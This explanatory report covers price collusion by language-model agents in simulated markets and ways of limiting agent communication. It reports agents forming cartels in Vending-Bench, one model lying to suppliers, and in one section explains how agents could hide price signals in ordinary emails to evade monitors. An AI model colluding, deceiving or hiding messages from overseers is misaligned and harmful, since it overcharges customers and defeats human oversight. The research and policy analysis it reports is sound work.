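The agents can collude without messages, but messages make it easier. Many prices satisfy the condition, and without messages an agent can suggest one only by raising its own price, which loses it customers until the other agent follows. With messages, they can agree on a price before either of them moves. Messages also let an agent explain a price cut. If one shop cuts its price to clear old stock, the other shop's agent may mistake this for cheating and start a price war that costs each shop 6 a week. An explanation could prevent the war, although an agent that was cheating would give the same one.

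Messages can also help end a price war. If the agents agree to return to the high price after one week, a misunderstanding costs them much less. But this weakens the threat, because an agent that undercuts gains 5 now and loses only 6 a week later. The high price then holds only if δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

### High prices without a word

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last updated August 2026) tested whether agents would reach high prices without communicating. In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was a program. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

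If each product costs $1 to supply, two sellers who thought only about the current period would charge $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. With the prompt that repeated the importance of profit, the sellers earned close to the monopolist's profit. The other prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged about $1.69. When the researchers repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged $1.79, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47.

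A later experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, makes it less likely that the agents charged high prices simply because they were bad at competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two agents told to consider only immediate profit charged roughly the competitive price, while two that took future profit into account charged about 22% more.

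Fish and colleagues also found that the agents' written plans affected their prices. The researchers went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average, whereas a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about 4 cents. The researchers erased the agent's other notes in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why the price moved in opposite directions.

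The agents retaliated only mildly. With the first prompt, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the agent's next price, and with the second prompt the cut was even smaller. The agents' expectation of a price war may have done more to keep prices up than their actual retaliation.

Buyers can also collude, at the seller's expense. In another test, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in their prompt that low bids bring higher profits often bid well below that and kept an average of 11.5% of the value as profit, compared with 0.6% for agents told that high bids win more often.

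### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model run firms that could each make two products, A and B. One firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. In each of 50 rounds, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a larger total quantity meant a lower price. The agents could not message each other and did not know when the game would end.

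In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative, two GPT-4.1 agents each became the only producer of one product. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level, while under complete collusion it would have been 67%.

Neither agent re-entered a market it had left, although doing so would have raised its short-term profit. By the study's formulas, each firm earns 1,800 a round if they divide the markets as a monopolist would, and about 1,444 if they compete in both. A firm that re-enters the other's market earns 2,000 a round until the other responds. If both firms then compete in both markets permanently, re-entry doesn't pay when δ is at least 0.36, so this division is easier to sustain than the high laptop price.

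Lin and colleagues take the agents' restraint as a sign that they understood the threat of retaliation. Habit is another possible explanation, since an agent that has stopped making a product gets no new evidence that it could sell it at a profit. Firms can also specialise without colluding if each makes what it makes best. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets when the costs were almost equal, at 49 and 50. Of the six models tested, many divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers.

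### What happens when sellers can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of messages by comparing ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they could not. In each session, five seller agents and five buyer agents, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. In the sessions with messages, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

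| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, and a warning that a regulator is watching | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, warning and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

When the sellers could send messages, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their private reasoning showed more signs of coordination. But the trade price rose by less than 3, which could be chance, and the sellers earned less in total, probably because they made fewer sales. The averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If those estimates are right, buyers lost more from missed trades than from higher prices.

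The chief executive's message, which threatened to decommission agents that didn't keep their margins healthy, raised the price twice as much as the channel did and cancelled the effect of the warning about the regulator. A company could therefore push its agents towards collusion with an ordinary demand for better margins.

Other simulations contain agreements in plain English. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about a simulated auction, agents could use a chat channel and were told to maximise profit. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", and ruled out undercutting. The prompt described the agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged it from considering whether the plan was legal.

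The most recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email each other. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there. Its successors did not steadily improve. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, that model fixed prices less often than earlier ones. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. (With so few runs, that gap could be chance.)

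Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5, released in September, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Its two opponents were different from Opus 5's and didn't collude either, but its repeated refusals suggest that the model itself had changed. Opus 5.5 still lied to its suppliers about what others charged.

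Agents can also break a price-fixing agreement as easily as any other promise. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in July's games and soon sold below it. Customers benefit when agents break such agreements. Training agents to keep their word would make them better partners in a stag hunt but also in a cartel, unless they learn to refuse to join one.

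### Agreements hidden in ordinary text

The vending agents' emails were easy to understand, but an agent that expected somebody to check its messages could try steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks ordinary. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) studied whether agents could use it to communicate without other agents noticing.

For example, two agents might share a rule under which "Thanks for your email" means 0 and "Thank you for your email" means 1. Eight such choices in routine emails can specify one of 256 prices (2⁸ = 256). A monitor that doesn't know the rule can look only for unusual patterns, and it won't find any if both phrases appear as often as they would in honest emails and in an order that looks random.

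Motwani and colleagues found that the models of the time had only limited ability to hide messages, although GPT-4 was clearly better at it than its predecessors. A later study, *Hidden in Plain Text*, found that models could develop hidden codes during training when the scoring rewarded them. Some of these codes survived both a monitor that screened the messages and software that reworded them. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much today's agents could hide.

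There is much less evidence of agents hiding agreements unprompted than of agents making them openly. In the market simulations, they reached high prices without communicating or discussed them in plain English, so they had no need for a code. Even if investigators couldn't decode the messages, they could still see that prices were too high, but they usually need more evidence than that to take the sellers to court.

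### What competition law can reach

Economists can call an outcome collusive because of its prices, but its legality depends mostly on how the sellers arrived at them. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. For example, they might tell each other what they plan to charge.

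A company is generally allowed to watch its competitors' prices and respond to them, even if everyone's prices end up high. Prosecutors therefore look for evidence that the companies coordinated, and a message that proposes a price of 63 and no undercutting is about as clear as such evidence gets. The silent agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues left no such message. They wrote plans to avoid price wars, but a private plan isn't an agreement with anyone. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that self-taught collusion may be very difficult to prosecute because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned.

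Asking an agent whether it will collude may not give a business a reliable answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no. Several sellers could get the same answer, use the same model in good faith and still end up overcharging their customers.

The case is harder when two agents make an explicit agreement that neither company asked for or knew about. The written record would show what the agents agreed, but a court would still have to decide whether to treat it as an agreement between the companies. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance," which suggests that prosecutors would not accept ignorance as an excuse.

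Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier without writing to each other. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues think their results support this approach. When one of two agents had less access to its competitor's past prices, the two charged 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%.

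These rules give companies an incentive to stop their agents from writing to competitors. Doing so would remove the easiest way to form a cartel, but also the best evidence of one. If prices stayed high anyway, customers would be no better off and the companies would be harder to prosecute.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Most of these markets have two sellers, often running on the same model with the same prompt. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with less similar sellers or more of them. Except where noted in the table, the agents take future profit into account and have the same information.

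| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| One agent that cares about the future and one that doesn't | 10% |
| A larger and a smaller version of a model | 21% |
| One language-model agent and one older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

The laptop example shows why the number of sellers matters. Suppose five shops split the same total profit of 20 at the high price, earning 4 each. A shop that undercuts still earns 15 for a week, and a price war leaves each with 1.6. The high price then holds only if δ is at least 0.82, compared with 0.45 for two shops. The figure for three sellers doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps in part because the competitive price itself normally falls when another seller joins. Differences in size between models didn't protect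 customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Agents can still collude when their prompts differ. When Fish and colleagues gave two agents different prompts from their study, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less than its competitor and earned more, so merchants who experiment with prompts might gradually drive the high prices down. But developers can't easily predict a prompt's effect. Fish and colleagues tried telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make undercutting more attractive. Prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

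Unlike real markets, most of these simulations also have no new competitors, changing costs or customers who look elsewhere. But Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have already adopted generative AI tools for pricing. Keppo and colleagues consider these deployments too recent for there to be large-scale public data on their effects.

The closest real-world evidence concerns older pricing programs. Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that margins at German petrol stations rose only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This fits the simulations, in which similar agents sustained higher prices than a mixture of different ones. The experiments are much closer to a town with two petrol stations using the same model than to a large online marketplace with hundreds of sellers.

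## Which limits on agent communication work, and what do they cost?

A rule that stopped sellers' agents from writing to each other would make cartels harder to form, but it would also stop a shop's agent from arranging a delivery with a courier's agent. Other limits also hinder useful work. Some block a message before an agent reads it, while others restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

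### Who may write to whom

A developer can keep a list of approved senders and have ordinary software drop every other message. Fewer strangers can then attempt a prompt injection, and text that copies itself spreads more slowly. If one reader in ten accepts such a text, it tends to spread when each agent writes to 20 others, but it dies out when each writes to only 5.

The list has to cover every channel, including accidental ones. In July 2026, OpenAI could have given each agent its own copy of the software store, which would have closed the accidental channel the agents found.

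Isolated agents may also sabotage each other's work because they don't know about each other, as Anthropic's agents did. Isolation doesn't prevent tacit collusion, which requires no messages.

### Fixed forms

In the laptop sale, the dishonest seller's agent disguised a question about the buyer's limit as a notice from the marketplace. A form with fields only for a price and a delivery date would prevent this, but it would also exclude any condition its designer didn't foresee, such as that the battery be original.

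In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed message forms with required fields for agents that use A2A and MCP. An agent can make an offer, accept one or leave. A program checks every message before delivery and returns any that break a firm rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. If a message only looks like a mistake, the program flags it but still delivers it.

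The researchers tested the design on two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 of B. One valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Their combined gain reaches its maximum of 400 when each takes all of the item it values more. An equal split of both items gives them 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum gained in negotiations that ended in a deal, from 30 attempts per condition.

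| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed forms | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed forms and checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

Every negotiation that used forms ended in a deal. Free conversation did nearly as well, at about 97% and 93%, after the researchers read one model's supposed failures and found agreements their software had missed. The smaller model stayed close to an equal split throughout, so although forms gave it a clear way to propose a better trade, they didn't lead it to look for one. The checks made its results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 15 percentage points to 8. Albayaydh and Zhao claim the same benefit for Scout, but its standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance.

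In one task, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the failures came partly from a flaw in their experiment and partly from the difficulty of getting three agents to accept an identical plan within six rounds.

Agents limited to filling in forms can still send secret signals. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz documented how some companies did this in an auction of American radio licences in 1996 and 1997. They ended their bids with the number of a market to warn a rival away from it. An agent could do the same with the last digits of a price. A marketplace can make this harder by accepting only round numbers, which costs traders very little.

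### Identity and authority

A signature can prove who sent a message, but a merchant also needs to know what the sender is allowed to do. The tests Mastercard recommends to merchants cover both. The merchant's software verifies the signature, compares the purchase with what the customer registered beforehand, and rejects it if the two don't match. If a customer has registered running shoes for up to $120 and a prompt injection causes the agent to try to buy a gift card, the software rejects the purchase. Google's AP2 standard can hold similar terms, and EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* lists spending limits, restrictions on merchants and controls on reuse.

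Customers lose some privacy when merchants can recognise an agent's user. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* lists loyalty discounts and personalised prices among the benefits of this recognition to merchants. A regular customer might get a better price, but a shop has less reason to offer a discount if it knows the customer has always paid full price.

Companies have written most of the working standards so far. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. It asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing standards and imposed no requirements.

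### Records that people can read

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the July attack because OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts. But a record prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time, and agents write too much for that. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked themselves. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

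Reading a sample of messages works better against long schemes than against single mistakes. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of messages has a 5% chance of seeing the one that leaks a password, but a 92% chance of seeing at least one of 50 messages about a cartel (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is difficult if the agents use a code. A full record also gives attackers something to steal, as Moltbook's exposed private conversations showed. A company that requires readable text gives up the faster option of letting agents exchange internal states.

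### Approval and spending caps

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and sent everything it had. The bot estimated the loss at about a quarter of a million dollars. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that the OpenAI employee who built the bot had told it to "make no mistakes". A cap on each payment, enforced by ordinary software, would have limited the loss without relying on the bot's judgement. Coinbase offers such caps for agents, and a separate account that holds only what the customer puts in.

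A spending cap has to apply to the total as well as to each payment, since ten purchases of $50 cost as much as one of $500. Even then, it wouldn't have stopped the laptop buyer's agent from overpaying, because the price was within its limit. Asking the buyer to approve the sale might not have helped either, because $1,190 would look acceptable if the buyer didn't know that the limit had leaked.

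People who have to approve dozens of purchases a day may also stop reading the requests. Requiring approval only for payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse is a sensible compromise. Talk Business & Politics describes a survey in which 61% of respondents wanted a "panic button" that halts a transaction instantly. The button would help with a slow series of purchases but not with a single transfer that takes a second.

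Customers and companies also seem to disagree about who should pay for mistakes. In the same survey, 63% of likely users ranked the company offering the AI service first or second for responsibility. Finder read the terms of five trading platforms, and all five put the risk of the agent's decisions on the customer.

### Letting a fixed program close the deal

The limits so far leave the bargaining to language models. Agents could instead find each other and discuss what they want, but let an ordinary program decide whether there is a deal. Suppose the lowest price a seller will accept is 60 and the highest a buyer will pay is 100. Each sends its figure privately to a program that neither controls. If the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, the program closes the sale at the midpoint, here 80. Otherwise it reports only that there is no deal. The program doesn't send either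 side the other's figure, and nobody can get a worse price out of it by arguing.

A seller who knows the midpoint rule can work out the buyer's figure by doubling the price and subtracting its own figure (2 × 80 − 60 = 100). The seller learns this too late to change the sale, but it could help next time.

Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration of this approach in which a customer's agent books a hotel room. The customer sets the dates, the number of guests and a maximum price. The hotel submits a sealed bid, and a program called the Arbiter checks whether a deal is possible. The customer must separately approve the deal before any money moves.

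The Arbiter also restricts repeated attempts to negotiate the same booking. Otherwise, a buyer's agent could offer different amounts and see which ones succeed. If it knew the hotel's minimum lay within a range of $128, it could find the exact dollar in seven tries by halving the range each time. An agent might still get around the rule by returning under another name, so the protection depends on verified identity. Cognizant has published no measurements of how well the Arbiter works and calls it a minimum viable implementation.

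### Why the parties may still misstate their limits

An agent can misstate its limit even when limits are sealed. If the seller above claims 70 instead of 60, the midpoint rises from 80 to 85. But if the buyer's true limit had been 65, that claim would have prevented a sale that could have benefited both.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far each side should exaggerate. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium under the midpoint rule, a seller with limit *s* and a buyer with limit *b* state

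25 + ⅔*s* and 8⅓ + ⅔*b*.

A seller whose limit is 60 therefore states 65 and a buyer whose limit is 100 states 75, so they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit is 80, the buyer states about 62 and there is no deal, even though the surplus is 20. The two trade only when the surplus is at least 25. They miss 44% of worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

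A better program can't remove this loss, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to every voluntary procedure that runs without a subsidy. A program could make honesty the best strategy by charging the buyer the seller's limit of 60 and paying the seller the buyer's limit of 100. Neither could then improve its own price by exaggerating, but somebody would have to supply the missing 40. In the example with limits from 0 to 100, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy can capture more than the same 84% of the gains.

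A program can get honest answers without a subsidy by fixing a price in advance, say 50, and asking each side only whether it accepts. Neither side can change the price, so neither gains by lying, and each learns only whether the other's limit is above or below 50. But this captures only 75% of the possible gains, and it would miss the sale where both sides would accept a price between 60 and 100.

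Models may not respond to these incentives as the theory assumes. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. The item was worth 90 to one agent and 65 or less to the other two. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's was 90 in only one of 30 and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100, though the agent that valued the item most always won.

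Albayaydh and Zhao present this as a striking difference in honesty. But the smaller model's bids averaged only about 1 below the true value, which looks more like imprecision than strategy. The mistakes cost nothing here because every winning bid was above 65. Against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth buying. The researchers draw the useful lesson that a company should retest its agent when it changes the underlying model, even if the market's rules stay the same.

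### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents can also bind themselves to actions. In the prisoner's dilemma about sharing data, suppose a contract makes any agent that withholds its data pay 3 to the other agent. If the other agent shares, withholding now yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from sharing. If the other agent withholds, sharing now yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from also withholding. Each agent therefore does better by sharing, whatever the other does.

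A mediator, a program that chooses on behalf of any agent that lets it, can achieve this without payments. If both agents use the mediator, it shares for both, and each gets 3. If only one does, the mediator withholds for that agent, so the other gets at most 1.

*CoopEval* (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, compared contracts, mediators, reputation and simple repetition in four such games between language-model agents. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models, while repetition worked much less well when partners varied. This is plausible because a contract or mediator changes what an agent gains in the current round, whereas repetition works only if the same partner is there to respond later.

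Reputation works only if partners can see an agent's record and refuse to deal with that agent. The GPT-5.2 agents in the restaurant game distrusted each other but couldn't refuse to deal with each other. An agent can also escape a bad record if it can register again under a new name.

Binding agreements can harm outsiders because cartels could use them too. Two sellers' agents could use the same kind of contract to fine whichever of them cut its price first. A court would refuse to enforce that contract, but an automatic program would collect the fine unless its operator had ruled out such agreements.

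### What an agent owes its user

Making a deal binding protects each side from the other, but not from its own agent. Anthropic has held talks with law firms about what it calls "negotiating norms", according to NDTV Profit. One idea is for the user to sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, compares this to a power of attorney. The document would let an employer check that an agent is allowed to accept a salary on somebody's behalf. Anthropic is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The Financial Times attributed these details to unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

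The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but a statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one. An agent with the same rule could say that its user won't pay over $1,000 when the real limit is $1,200, but it couldn't invent a rival offer. Developers would have to decide whether their agents should follow that distinction.

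Colliander writes that Anthropic's September report on Project Swap also draws on rules for human representatives. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The report suggests that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

The test of understanding looks the most practical, because Anthropic has already measured how well its agents ranked books for their owners. A regulator would need to choose a pass mark, which should be higher for a mortgage than for a book. A duty to get the best price is harder to apply to haggling than to share trading, because shares have a public price, while nobody can say for certain what the most eager buyer would have paid for a broken bike. For used goods, the duty might have to cover what the agent did, such as how many buyers it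 contacted.

An agent can also fail its user because its developer profits from the failure. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) points out that no rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts of interest, and it proposes a legal duty of loyalty for agents that serve consumers, particularly in finance and healthcare. This duty would need limits, since an agent perfectly loyal to a seller would join a profitable cartel. The duty would also restrict cooperative agents like those in Project Swap, unless their owners had agreed to let them compromise.

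Regulators have not yet said which existing duties apply. In June 2026, seven members of the US Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission when a trading agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*.

### Walmart's terms for agents

Walmart combines many of these limits in the Agent Gateway, an MCP server it announced on 21 October 2026. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse can use it to search for and buy products (Tabassum and Brown, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*). Each agent has its own profile in the customer's account, which keeps its purchases separate from the customer's. The customer can approve every purchase or set a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can remove the agent at any time (Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves*). Walmart likens this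 to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents* lists further rules. An agent may not go beyond what the buyer intended, see payment details or use information that it doesn't need for the task. Walmart blocks agents that break the terms, and its ordinary returns policy applies when an agent buys something the customer didn't expect. The returns policy, a kind of protection that Lobstar Wilde's owner lacked, may be the most useful of these because it works whether the mistake came from an injection, a misunderstanding or a weak model.

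The main drawback is that the seller controls what the agent sees. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* reports that Walmart hasn't disclosed how it ranks products for an agent, how many it sends or whether any are paid placements. In a test by the article's author, nine models bought an obviously fake bargain 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed later. The test didn't include Muse, and Walmart may rank its products fairly, but customers can't easily check whether it does.

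### Open exchange or isolation by default

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. No single limit suits all three. More communication could have prevented the sabotage among Anthropic's agents, where miscoordination turned into conflict, but it also makes a cartel easier to form. Letting agents bind themselves to agreements can end a conflict, but it also lets them commit to threats.

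Supporters of open exchange want any agent to be able to find and deal with any other, as people can visit any website. Cognizant argues that agents from different developers should be able to trade without depending on one company's platform. The economic case is Shahidi and colleagues' argument about transaction costs. An agent saves its user more effort if it can approach sellers the user has never heard of, and a list of approved contacts excludes those sellers.

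The main argument for isolating agents by default is security. A developer can't predict every message a stranger might send, so it is safer to close all links and open only those a task needs. A missed bargain also usually does less harm than a stolen password. The tests on OpenClaw support closing links by default, since only a sandbox stopped attacks from spreading.

Much of the disagreement is about agents that can do everything. A developer can instead split the work, so that an agent that only collects price quotes uses an open network, while the agent with the user's money has a spending cap and leaves a program to close the deal. This makes haggling somewhat less flexible, but Cognizant recommends a version of it even though it argues for openness.

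It is still unsettled who decides which agents get in. According to Search Engine Journal, Fortune reported in November that Amazon was discussing with Meta whether to let Muse back in. Search results and advertising were among the main issues. Those are commercial concerns, so a company's list of approved agents may protect its own revenue as much as its customers.
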